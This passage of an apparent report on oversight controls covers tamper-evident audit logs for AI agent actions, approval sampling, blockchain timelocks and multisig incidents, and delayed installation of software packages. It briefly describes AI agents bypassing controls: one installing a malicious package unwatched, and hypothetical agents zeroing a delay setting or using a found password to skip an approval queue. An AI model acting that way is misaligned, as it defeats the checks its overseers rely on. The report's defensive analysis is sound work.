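F₂ = H(E₂, F₁)

and, in general, Fₙ = H(Eₙ, Fₙ₋₁). Suppose somebody changes entry 8,102 to say that an agent deleted 400 accounts, when the original figure was 40,000. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened.

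| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,101 | 3f0a | 3f0a |
| 8,102 | 91c7 | d25e |
| 8,103 | 6be4 | 08b9 |

The fingerprint of entry 8,103 has changed too, although nobody edited its text. To hide the edit, the administrator would have to replace every later fingerprint. A computer can do this in seconds, so someone outside the company needs to hold a copy of the latest one. If the company sends it to an auditor every evening, the auditor already has 6be4 and can see that 08b9 doesn't match. The auditor can also detect the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. An edit made before that evening's fingerprint is sent could still go undetected.

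Developers are starting to build such logs for agents. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* includes one that links its entries by hashes. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft with no status as an internet standard, proposes a standard format for audit records. An earlier version also includes digital signatures and an external register to act as the witness. Courts often accept ordinary business records, so Sato goes too far in that version by calling an ordinary log file "legally worthless". But such a file is weak evidence when the company under investigation can edit it.

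### A sample entry for an approved deletion

This invented entry follows 8,103 in the chain. The software writes it after both approvals and before it deletes anything.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and action | Entry 8,104, action D-2291 |
| Proposal | 1 December 2026, 09:12, from agent records-2 (model version 5.1), working for Priya Nair, data operations |
| Exact action | Delete the 412 customer accounts on list L-77 from the live database (list fingerprint e83b) |
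| Rule | Deleting more than 100 customer accounts needs two approvers |
| Recovery | Possible from backup until 31 December 2026; Nair's team tested the backup on 28 November |
| Agent's stated reason | "These accounts closed more than seven years ago, so the retention period has ended." |
| What both approvers saw | Dry-run count of 412, closing dates, balances, and the register of accounts the company must keep for court cases (saved screen, fingerprint 5d90) |
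| Tom Reid, records manager | Opened 10:02, approved 10:15. "Compared L-77 with the court-case register. No account is on both." |
| Aisha Khan, customer accounts | Opened 11:30, approved 11:41. "Opened 20 accounts at random. All closed before December 2019, none has a balance." |
| Expiry of approval | 1 December 2026, 15:00 |
| Time of entry | 11:41 |
| Previous fingerprint | 6be4 |
| This entry's fingerprint | c17f |

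The approvers' reasons are short, but an auditor can check both. The database should show that Khan opened 20 accounts between 11:30 and 11:41. The two approvers looked for different mistakes. A later entry with the same action number records how many accounts the software deleted, so an auditor can read this entry without knowing how the deletion turned out.

### How many approvals to check

A large bank can't re-examine every approval, so its auditors take a random sample. Suppose a share *q* of approvals is defective, for instance because the approver had no authority or gave a reason that the evidence contradicts. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defective approval is therefore

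1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1%, 300 checks give about a 95% chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), or about 3/*q* when *q* is small.

| Share of approvals that are defective | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every defective approval they read. If they recognise only half, *q* is effectively halved, so 300 checks give a 78% chance and a 95% chance requires about 600.

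The formula also assumes a large pool. If a company has only 1,000 approvals a year and ten are defective, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including at least one defective approval. A company with 300 high-impact approvals a year can read them all.

If 300 random checks find no bad approvals, the defect rate is probably below 1%, but a bank with 50,000 approvals could still have nearly 500 bad ones. If exactly one of the 50,000 was disastrous, the sample had a 0.6% chance of including it. Random checks measure whether the approval process works, but they are a poor way to find a particular bad payment. It makes sense to examine all the largest and least reversible actions and sample the rest, including those that SAFR marks "observe". The auditor should draw the sample after the approvals, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked.

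### Judging a decision after it has gone wrong

Many audits begin because something went wrong, so the auditor knows an outcome that the approvers couldn't have known. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

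Knowing the outcome also changes how professionals judge each other's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in cases where a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

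An auditor of AI actions could be just as unfair to someone who approved a sensible deletion that exposed an unknown fault in the backups. The opposite mistake, letting a careless approval pass, is probably more common, since most careless approvals do no harm and nobody investigates them. Auditors can avoid both mistakes more easily if they first judge each entry with the outcome hidden, and if the failures are mixed with a random sample of ordinary approvals. This won't work for a famous accident, because the auditor will recognise it.

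### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

Entry 8,104 contains only a fingerprint of the list of 412 customers. The log is designed so that nobody can remove anything, so if the entry named the customers, the company would be keeping data it claimed to have deleted. The company can store the list elsewhere and destroy it without breaking the chain once the backup has expired and the audit period has passed.

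A fingerprint can still reveal short pieces of data. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone could compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the data before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the string secret and destroys it along with the list. LatticeFlow AI, which publishes a catalogue of controls for AI systems, also recommends setting retention periods and restricting who can read the logs.

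Storage is fairly cheap. Suppose a bank logs 50,000 agent actions a day at 2 megabytes each, including saved screens. A year's records take up 36,500 gigabytes and cost about $730 a month to store at $0.02 per gigabyte per month. If 100 of those actions a day need two approvers, and each spends two minutes writing a reason at $90 an hour, the writing costs $600 a day. Building the system costs extra, and Boksic argues that SAFR requires firms to capture the full content of every request, which many can't yet do.

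Detailed records also put the approvers under surveillance. The sample entry shows how long Reid and Khan had the request open, which is useful to an auditor but also to a manager who wants faster approvals. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which this kind of record-keeping raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance from staff. An approver who knows that the company measures reading time can also leave the request open without reading it, then approve it.

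### When written reasons become boilerplate

People who have to write a reason fifty times a day will soon paste "reviewed, no concerns" into the box. Some will copy the agent's explanation or have a language model write one, so the record will contain a machine's reason under a person's name. This is a serious objection to requiring written reasons, because such a record looks more reassuring than an empty box but gives auditors no more information.

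A longer form would probably make the problem worse. A better form would ask one question whose answer the auditor can check, such as which register the approver compared the list with. If Reid says he opened the court-case register but its log has no entry for him, the auditor has found a defective approval. Software can also count how often the same wording recurs. If 300 approvals in a row have the same reason, either people have stopped reading or the decision is so routine that a fixed rule could make it.

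The Business Times' opinion piece on measuring oversight says a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. That seems right if the approver examines each request, but if they sign without doing so, the signature only gives the company someone to blame.

How seriously people take the task also depends on who will read what they write. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. People thought more self-critically when they knew before deciding that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. If they learned this only after committing themselves, they mostly defended the choice they had made. A company would therefore do well to have an auditor from outside the approvers' department read some of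 their reasons, and to tell the approvers this in advance.

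## Time delays and multiple signatures on blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Some blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and change only by set procedures. Smart contracts are a useful case for studying mandatory delay and approval by several people, because code enforces both controls and the failures are public.

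### How a timelock works

Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, where people deposit digital money to earn interest or to borrow against it. Its timelock is a contract that holds every change to the service for a set time before it takes effect. According to OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the code, the aim was to give users at least two days' public warning so they could withdraw their money if the administrators turned malicious or made a change users disliked.

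A change enters the queue with an exact instruction and an earliest execution time. If someone queues it at time *t* and the delay is *d*, the earliest time *e* has to satisfy

*e* ≥ *t* + *d*

and the change can take effect only at a time *x* such that

*e* ≤ *x* ≤ *e* + 14 days.

The change expires at the end of this 14-day grace period. A copy of the code on PulseChain, a blockchain that began as a duplicate of Ethereum, limits the delay *d* to between 2 and 30 days. *Compound V2*, a programmer's guide by cursedid0l, gives the same limits.

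Like the approval gate for payments, the timelock checks a stored fingerprint before it acts. This fingerprint also covers the earliest execution time, so nobody can move the change to an earlier time. Cancelling a change removes its fingerprint from the queue.

Any change to the delay must itself wait out the current delay. If the delay is seven days, a reduction to two days takes effect only after seven days, and nobody can set the delay below two. Compound added a 30-day maximum after OpenZeppelin warned that a badly formed instruction could accidentally set an enormous delay and freeze the timelock.

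The timelock is the last stage of a longer process. Compound describes two days of review, three days of voting by holders of its COMP token, and two days in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. During that time the person who proposed the change can cancel it. Anyone else can cancel it only if the proposer no longer controls enough votes to make a proposal. A user who spots a dangerous change that voters have already approved therefore usually can't stop it, but can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

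### Requiring several signatures

A multi-signature wallet, or multisig, acts only when *m* of its *n* keyholders sign. Dual authorisation with two fixed approvers is a 2-of-2 wallet, while a 3-of-5 wallet needs any three of five people. If a thief gets hold of each key with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least *m* keys is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

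where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keys from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that enough keyholders are available in an emergency, if *p* is instead the chance of reaching each one. The table uses invented figures of 5% for theft and 80% for availability.

| Signatures needed | Thief gets enough keys | Enough keyholders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 64% |
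| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 85% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 98% |

With these figures, a 3-of-5 wallet is both safer and easier to use than a 2-of-2 wallet. A company that requires two named managers to approve a payment could get a similar benefit by letting any three of five approve it, though each payment would then need three reviews instead of two.

Many services require multisig approval before a change enters a timelock. Suppose a lending contract accepts changes only from its timelock, and the timelock accepts them only from a wallet that needs three of five signatures. An engineer means to raise the interest rate for borrowers from 5% to 6% but types 60%.

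| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The engineer submits the change to the wallet |
| Monday, 15:00 | A third keyholder signs, and the wallet queues the change for Wednesday at 15:00 |
| Tuesday | A borrower reads the queue, sees 60% and warns the keyholders |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | Three keyholders sign a cancellation |

If nobody had noticed, the 60% rate could have taken effect at any time in the two weeks from Wednesday at 15:00. After the cancellation, the corrected change has to start again and wait another two days.

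### A payout Compound couldn't stop in 2021

Proposal 62, an approved change to how Compound rewarded users with COMP tokens, took effect on 29 September 2021. A bug made the service pay some users far too much, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were no administrative controls to stop the payments and that any change had to go through the seven-day process, NewsBTC's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug* reported.

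The first proposal to halt the rewards listed about 280,000 COMP as at risk. Leshner later put the figure at 490,000, worth about $150 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*. Losses grew from about $70 million on 1 October to more than $110 million on 3 October, by which time users had voluntarily returned about a third of the tokens. A repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. It had to wait even though Compound recorded 1,037,107 votes for it and none against.

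OpenZeppelin had warned in 2019 that the timelock would also stop honest administrators from acting quickly on a critical bug. Compound's answer was a "pause guardian", an emergency role that could immediately suspend new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, but not the payment of rewards.

The week-long process hadn't caught the bug in Proposal 62 either. Tally (2021), a site that tracks such votes, lists an April proposal to add the two-day review so that people could look for errors, and to lengthen voting from 2.63 days to three. The change evidently passed, since by September every fix took seven days, about 2.4 days longer than before. Nobody seems to have counted the errors that the review did catch, so one expensive miss doesn't show that it was a waste of time.

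Blockworks explains that the process was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through. That is a good reason to delay a new payout rule, but a much weaker one to delay stopping a payout. Suspending rewards for a week would have annoyed honest users, but it could have kept most of the 490,000 COMP in the contract.

### Beanstalk's emergency vote in 2022

Beanstalk issues a digital token meant to stay close to $1. According to Halborn's *Explained*, a Beanstalk proposal with two-thirds of the votes could skip the standard process and take effect after 24 hours. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this faster route to approve proposals that sent Beanstalk's money to the attacker.

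Reports of how much was stolen from Beanstalk differ. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), the developers' statement, gives about $77 million in user assets. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) uses the higher figure in its headline. Halborn puts the total at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The larger figures probably include Beanstalk's own tokens, which the developers left out.

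Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the attacker temporarily gained two-thirds of the votes by borrowing over a billion dollars through a flash loan, which has to be repaid within the same transaction. Beanstalk counted the votes held at that moment, so the attacker could approve the proposals and have the contract carry them out before repaying the loan.

The 24-hour wait didn't prevent this because it came before the decisive vote. The proposals were public during that day, but they didn't yet have the votes to pass, and apparently nobody who could stop them recognised the danger. Once they had the votes, the attacker took the money immediately. A delay between approval and execution would have given the developers time to see an approved proposal that emptied the contract. They shut off voting and paused Beanstalk soon after the attack, so even a few hours would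 probably have helped. Compound also records each voter's weight before voting begins, so votes borrowed later don't count.

Before relaunching, Beanstalk gave a multisig wallet the job of carrying out changes approved by vote. Under Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), the wallet would need signatures from five of seven keyholders at first, and five of nine later. At most four keyholders could come from the development team, so its members couldn't act without an outsider. Each keyholder was expected to check the code and publish a signed message confirming the review, partly to limit "blind signing", or approving a transaction without knowing what it does. According to Beanstalk's later documentation, a two-thirds vote can still take effect after 24 hours, but only if the multisig carries it out.

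The keyholders were to be anonymous to the public and to each other. This makes it harder for an outsider to bribe or threaten them, but users can't check whether nine keys belong to nine independent people. Only Publius (the project's pseudonymous founders) and their lawyer would have the list of names. Publius would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that people could verify the list if the lawyer had to release it.

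### Several signers and one false screen at Bybit in 2025

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's own currency. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps away from everyday use for safety, and moving it required at least three signers. Their screens misrepresented the transaction, and they approved it.

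The signers used software from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how attackers tricked one of the supplier's developers, took over his computer and altered the page that Bybit's staff used. The security company Sygnia reached a similar conclusion in an interim report, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), which attributes the theft to the North Korean group Lazarus.

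The multisig enforced its rule correctly, since it received enough genuine signatures. But all the signers relied on the same compromised page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. Relying on the same page pushes the correlation between the signers' mistakes close to 1 in the two-checker formula used for face matches, so the extra signers gave little more protection than one.

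Adding signers wouldn't have solved the problem. In the earlier table, a thief had a 0.12% chance of stealing enough keys from a 3-of-5 wallet. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone takes over the page all the signers use. The total risk is then about 1.1%, and moving to a 5-of-9 wallet reduces it only to about 1.0%.

Having one signer read the transaction with different software on a separate device would help more, because attackers would then have to falsify what both devices show. Automated monitoring is a less certain substitute. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who warned that a transaction obtained by deception can look normal to software trained to spot unusual patterns.

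A timelock could have helped too, because the queue would have shown the real instruction to anyone who read it without using the altered page. But an exchange has to pay customers who withdraw money, so if every transfer from the cold wallet took two days, Bybit would need to keep more money in wallets with weaker protection.

### Losses without a timelock in 2026

On 1 April 2026, Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million. Drift said that an attacker had rapidly taken over its Security Council's administrative powers, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* puts the loss at $285 million and describes it as a governance failure rather than a code failure.

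Hypernative (2026) blames the Drift theft on the missing delay. It reports that on 27 March Drift moved the council to a new multisig with four new signers out of five and a timelock of zero seconds. It argues that better key protection and more signers address how attackers get in, but not why they can take so much money once they do. Hypernative sells security products, and it says the move came nine days before the theft, although its own date puts it five days before. Still, Drift had a timelock setting and had left it at zero, a value that Compound's code would have rejected.

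Drift also said the attack involved "durable nonces", a Solana feature that stops a signed transaction from expiring within minutes. Durable nonces have legitimate uses, such as when signers are in different time zones, but they also remove the expiry that approval binding depends on.

On 30 April an attacker with Wasabi's only administrator key took $5.9 million in three minutes. Rekt (2026) notes that Wasabi had neither a multisig nor a timelock. Blockaid, a monitoring company, detected the theft while it was happening but had no time to act. The day's wait at Beanstalk had left time to stop the proposals, but nobody did.

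A delay is useful only if someone inspects the queue before it ends, recognises the problem and can cancel the action. A person who checks a two-day queue once a week sees about two entries in seven (29%) before they take effect. If they recognise half of the dangerous ones they see, they can stop about 14% of all dangerous actions. Checking every day raises this to 50% with the same delay. A person who has no power to cancel can't stop any, although users may still be able to withdraw their money.

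### Limits on emergency overrides

Compound's inability to stop a payout quickly and Beanstalk's fast route for approving one suggest that an override should be able to stop actions more easily than it can start them. A mistaken pause usually causes a delay, while a mistaken transfer can lose everything in the contract. The designs below differ in how far they follow this principle.

| Override | Power | Limit |
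|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk's emergency vote, 2022 | Make any change after 24 hours | Two-thirds of votes, counted at that instant |
| Beanstalk's later multisig | Pause the service or make an urgent repair without a vote | Five signatures and a public notice |
| Compound's pause guardian | Suspend four functions at once | Can't restart them or stop users withdrawing |
| Element's timelock | Extend the wait | Only once for each action |

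Element's *Timelock* has the most cautious override, because a person who misuses it can only delay an action, and not forever. The riskiest power that Beanstalk kept is the multisig's power to make urgent repairs, since five keyholders could change the code immediately. The 2022 plan also required them to report afterwards which powers they had used and why, which helps an audit but doesn't recover stolen money.

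Even a power that can only stop things gives its holder an advantage. OpenZeppelin pointed out that a dishonest guardian at Compound could make risky bets with borrowed money and then suspend forced sales if the bets went badly. It also found that such a guardian could interfere with its own replacement. Compound fixed the replacement problem by letting only the administrator transfer the role, and it removed the guardian's original power to restart functions.

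The limits on an override need protection as well. OpenZeppelin (2022) audited a voting system with an emergency route that anyone could use after posting a large bond and waiting for a minimum period. It found that the code didn't validate new values for the bond or the waiting period, so a careless change could have left the route with almost no limits.

Emergency stops can work. In 2026 someone spent $20,200 on votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the operators of Neutron and of a connected network, Cosmos Hub, paused both, which limited the loss to $1.8 million. The pause stopped Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours, including for people who had nothing to do with the attack. Saving up to $7.7 million seems to justify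 that disruption, though it would not if false alarms happened every week.

### What carries over to AI agents

The queue is easy to copy, and Railway's 48-hour wait for deleting a volume already works similarly. The rule that changes to the delay must also wait is just as important for agents. Without it, an agent that can edit the settings could reduce the 48 hours to zero and then delete the database.

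The Bybit theft is also relevant to companies, which often have all their approvers use one dashboard. If an attacker or a software fault changes the account number on that dashboard, both managers will approve the wrong payment. One of them should see the payment details through a separate route, such as the bank's own app.

Enforcement is harder to transfer from blockchains to companies. A smart contract applies the same procedure to everyone, and even its developers can't skip a timelock unless the code allows it. In most companies, a delay applies only to the routes people remembered to cover. An administrator with the database password can bypass the queue, and so can an agent that finds the password in a file.

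Most agent actions also lack a public queue. Compound's users have reason to read proposed changes because their own money is at stake, and they can leave before a bad one takes effect. A customer usually doesn't know that an agent is going to delete their account. The company can't publish every payment or medical record, but it can tell the affected customer and give them a few days to object or download their data.

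AI agents can also propose far more actions than blockchain projects do. Compound had reached only its 64th proposal by October 2021, while a busy agent might propose that many actions in an hour. People would soon stop reading a queue that long, as they do with approval prompts, and the Compound bug got through even though the queue was nearly empty. A company should therefore delay only rare actions and name the person who checks the queue each day.

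## Waiting before installing new software, and testing during the wait

Someone still has to examine a delayed action, and in most companies that has to be an employee. With newly published software, outsiders do much of the examining, because anyone can download and inspect a public release. Many developers therefore wait until a new version has been public for some days before installing it, a practice they call a dependency cooldown.

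A package is reusable code that other programs depend on. Its maintainers publish it to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program called a package manager downloads the package and any others it depends on. An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version under a trusted name, and people worldwide can install it within seconds.

### Installs that nobody watches

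On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that the first public project adopted it five minutes later, through Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically. At least 895 public projects upgraded to a malicious version. Bots proposed 154 of the upgrades GitGuardian could still examine, and 95 of those reached the project's main code. In 50 cases a bot also approved the merge, so no person had to look at the change.

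AI agents increase the number of unattended installs. GitGuardian helped investigate a case in which a coding agent decided to update the packages in an experimental project and installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. The affected company wasn't monitoring the project, and staff discovered the infection only because a machine was unusually busy.

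Automated installation raises the risk of getting a malicious release because most are available only briefly. The malicious version of axios was up for about three hours. A developer who installs packages once a week at a random time has a 3 in 168 chance, or 1.8%, of installing during those three hours, while an automated build that fetches the latest versions every hour is certain to do so.

### Which tools wait by default

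*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys the tools that offer a waiting period, and *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes several defaults. The table shows each tool's default waiting period.

| Tool | Default wait |
|---|---|
| pnpm 11, a package manager for JavaScript | 24 hours |
| npm's own package manager | None when the setting arrived in February 2026 |
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security fixes |
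| Renovate, another update bot, with its "best practices" settings | 3 days, for npm packages |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days, which users can't change |
| Extensions for the code editor VS Code | 2 hours, for automatic updates from most publishers |

The Python tools pip, uv and Poetry also have a setting for this, as does Ruby's Bundler. Rust's Cargo has one only in its experimental version. Developers of the tools for Go, PHP and Dart were still discussing it, and Nesbitt found no discussion of it for Maven or Gradle, which many Java projects use.

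The settings are easy to get wrong. Nesbitt counts at least fourteen names for them. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* points out that npm measures the wait in days and pnpm measures it in minutes. Someone who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm gets a wait of seven minutes. According to Schneider, pip's setting silently does nothing if the registry doesn't supply upload times, and some company mirrors don't supply them.

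*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 of them (9%) adopted a wait between July 2025, when GitHub introduced the option, and April 2026. One further project had written "default" instead of "default-days", so its four-day wait had no effect. About 63% of the settings that projects kept used a general wait of seven days. Warnings from code-checking tools prompted more than half of the adoptions made purely for security, and one such tool, zizmor, flags any wait under seven days. Some projects may therefore have chosen seven days to avoid a warning. GitHub has since made three days the default, so many more projects probably wait now.

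An agent can also bypass the wait by accident, for example by installing a package with pip in a company that set the wait only in uv. GitGuardian therefore recommends configuring every package manager, including the ones nobody uses. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how Semgrep introduced a one-week wait and added guidance on it to the instructions its coding agents read. Such instructions help prevent accidents, but an agent that can edit the settings file can still bypass the wait by setting it to zero. A company can prevent this by having agents install only from an internal copy of the registry that withholds new releases.

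### How long malicious releases stay available

William Woodruff, an open-source developer, made the best-known case for waiting in November 2025. He examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. According to Nesbitt, eight were discovered less than a week after the malicious release, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of the harm. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes Woodruff's estimate that waiting "a week (or two)" would reduce exposure by 80–90%, which suggests that the second week would have stopped perhaps one more attack. With only ten cases, the true share of attacks discovered within a week could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, even if the cases were a random sample.

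Many malicious releases in 2025 and 2026 were available for only a few hours. They include the releases of chalk and debug, which were among Woodruff's ten cases. The times below come from Schneider, GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

| Package | Date | How long the malicious version was available |
|---|---|---|
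| Nx | August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| axios | March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Hours |
| xinference | April 2026 | Until some hours after the first user's report |
| TanStack | May 2026 | Until some hours after the first reports |
| durabletask, from Microsoft | May 2026 | About 2 hours |

A three-day wait would very probably have avoided all seven, and waits of 7 or 14 days would have done no better. Longer waits help only with slower discoveries, such as the two in Woodruff's sample that took a week or more. The sample includes the XZ backdoor of 2024, which an attacker planted in a widely used compression tool after a long effort to win its maintainer's trust.

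Waiting doesn't help when an attacker changes an old version instead of publishing a new one. Projects often run shared build scripts from GitHub, called Actions, and refer to them by a version label that the publisher can move. Schneider reports that on 24 June 2026 an attacker moved 23 labels of one popular Action to malicious code, which every project using those labels would have run on its next build. Projects can guard against this by referring to the exact code by its fingerprint, which works like approval binding. But GitGuardian found cases where Renovate had automatically replaced the fingerprint with that of the malicious code.

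StepSecurity, which sells defences against these attacks, counted 56 attacks on trusted software in about a year, 50 of them since February 2026. In some of them, attackers moved the labels on six GitHub Actions and rewrote the labels on a group of PHP packages. It's therefore misleading to apply Woodruff's 80% to all attacks on software suppliers.

These lists also contain only attacks that somebody discovered. Including backdoors that everyone has missed would make waiting look less effective. People probably discover attacks on famous packages fastest. If a package has 40 users and no security company scans it, a week without reported problems is very weak evidence that a release is safe. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to write malware that stays inactive until the usual wait is over.

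*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, a critical analysis of the practice, offers a rough way to compare different waits. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* assumes that people find half of malicious releases in half a day on average, 30% in three days and 20% in 60 days. With exponentially distributed discovery times, the share still undiscovered after *d* days is

0.5·e^(−2*d*) + 0.3·e^(−*d*/3) + 0.2·e^(−*d*/60).

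Under these assumptions, the table shows the share of compromises that each wait would prevent. The benefit depends heavily on how soon the user would have installed the release without a wait.

| Wait | User who updates weekly | Bot that installs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21% | 70% |
| 7 days | 39% | 79% |
| 14 days | 53% | 84% |

The discovery times are guesses, but the gap between the columns would remain with other plausible guesses. A person who updates weekly already avoids many of the short-lived releases by luck. A company that replaces that person with an agent loses this protection and needs to add a deliberate wait.

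### Whether waiting depends on other people's losses

The most common moral objection to waiting is that people who wait use everyone else as test subjects. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, describes those who install immediately as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and argues that waiting can't work for a whole community. If everybody waits a week, malicious releases might go undiscovered for a week longer.

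According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replied that users who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version. The incidents partly support both sides. StepSecurity says its own scanner flagged the malicious axios release, but xinference's maintainers withdrew the bad versions after a user complained.

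Suppose scanners alone find 70% of malicious releases within three days, and reports from victims raise this to 90%. If every user waited three days, discovery would fall towards 70%, so waiting would be less useful but would still help users avoid most malicious releases. The objection therefore weakens as scanners improve and discovery depends less on victims. It also applies to people who wait for a new phone's faults to appear before buying one, and few people would call that immoral.

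Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for some days before distributing it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers so that any of them could veto a release they didn't make. The queue would also protect users who have never heard of waiting periods, and Woodruff agreed that it would be preferable.

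But a queue also delays a maintainer who adds a feature to one package and wants to use it in another the same afternoon. Woodruff doubts that registries can easily take instant publication away now that developers expect it. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue by April 2026. A small Ruby registry, gem.coop, offers a similar 48-hour hold, but users have to choose it. The idea is at least workable, since the Linux distribution Debian has long moved new versions from its "unstable" collection to "testing" after two to ten days.

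### Security fixes that arrive late

A new release may also repair a flaw that attackers already know about, and in that case waiting is more dangerous than installing it immediately. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* estimates the added exposure. It assumes that 25 flaws a year become public in the packages a service uses, and that a team without a wait installs each fix within a day. An eight-day wait then adds seven days of exposure per flaw, or 175 days a year.

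On the other side, the model assumes that the team comes across one malicious release every ten years. The wait lowers the chance of installing that release by 14.5 percentage points. It therefore pays only if one compromise costs at least as much as

175 / (0.1 × 0.145) ≈ 12,000

days of exposure to a known flaw. The analysis concludes that most teams are nowhere near this figure, and that only something like a payment company should wait more than a day.

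Waiting and installing immediately carry equal risk if an unpatched flaw has a 1 in 12,000 chance per day of leading to a break-in as damaging as one from a malicious release. A flaw in a public login page may well be more dangerous than that, but many flaws are in code that the company never runs, so the condition is easier to meet than it looks. If the team came across a malicious release every year instead of every ten years, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 1,200 per day. According to the analysis, its inputs are guesses and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

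Most of the calculated harm from waiting also disappears if the tool lets security fixes through at once. Dependabot does this, and Elixir's package manager lifts the wait when the installed version has a known flaw. The objection still applies to tools that hide every new release. With uv, a developer has to exempt a package by hand to get its fix, and *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* predicts that nobody will remove the exemptions. Semgrep instead gave one recently installed package an exception with a fixed date, so later releases still had to wait.

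Attackers may try to use an exemption for security fixes, as they may with any emergency override. Readers debating Brockmeier's article suggested releasing a new version early if it came with a formal report of a flaw, but one replied that anybody can issue such reports. Another reader pointed out that language models can now recognise that a code change repairs a security flaw and then write an attack. Delaying a fix is therefore risky as soon as it is public, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix.

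The analysis recommends skipping the wait and testing updates later, just before they reach customers. This works well for ordinary bugs but badly for malware that steals credentials. According to StepSecurity, a malicious package typically runs as soon as a developer's machine or build server installs it, and doesn't need to reach the live system. The attacker may therefore have the credentials before the tests begin.

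### When a delay is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a general test for any cool-down. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *D*(*t*) the chance that a wait of length *t* leads someone to discover the harm and stop the action, *L* the loss avoided and *C*(*t*) the cost of waiting. The wait is worthwhile if

*p* · *D*(*t*) · *L* > *C*(*t*).

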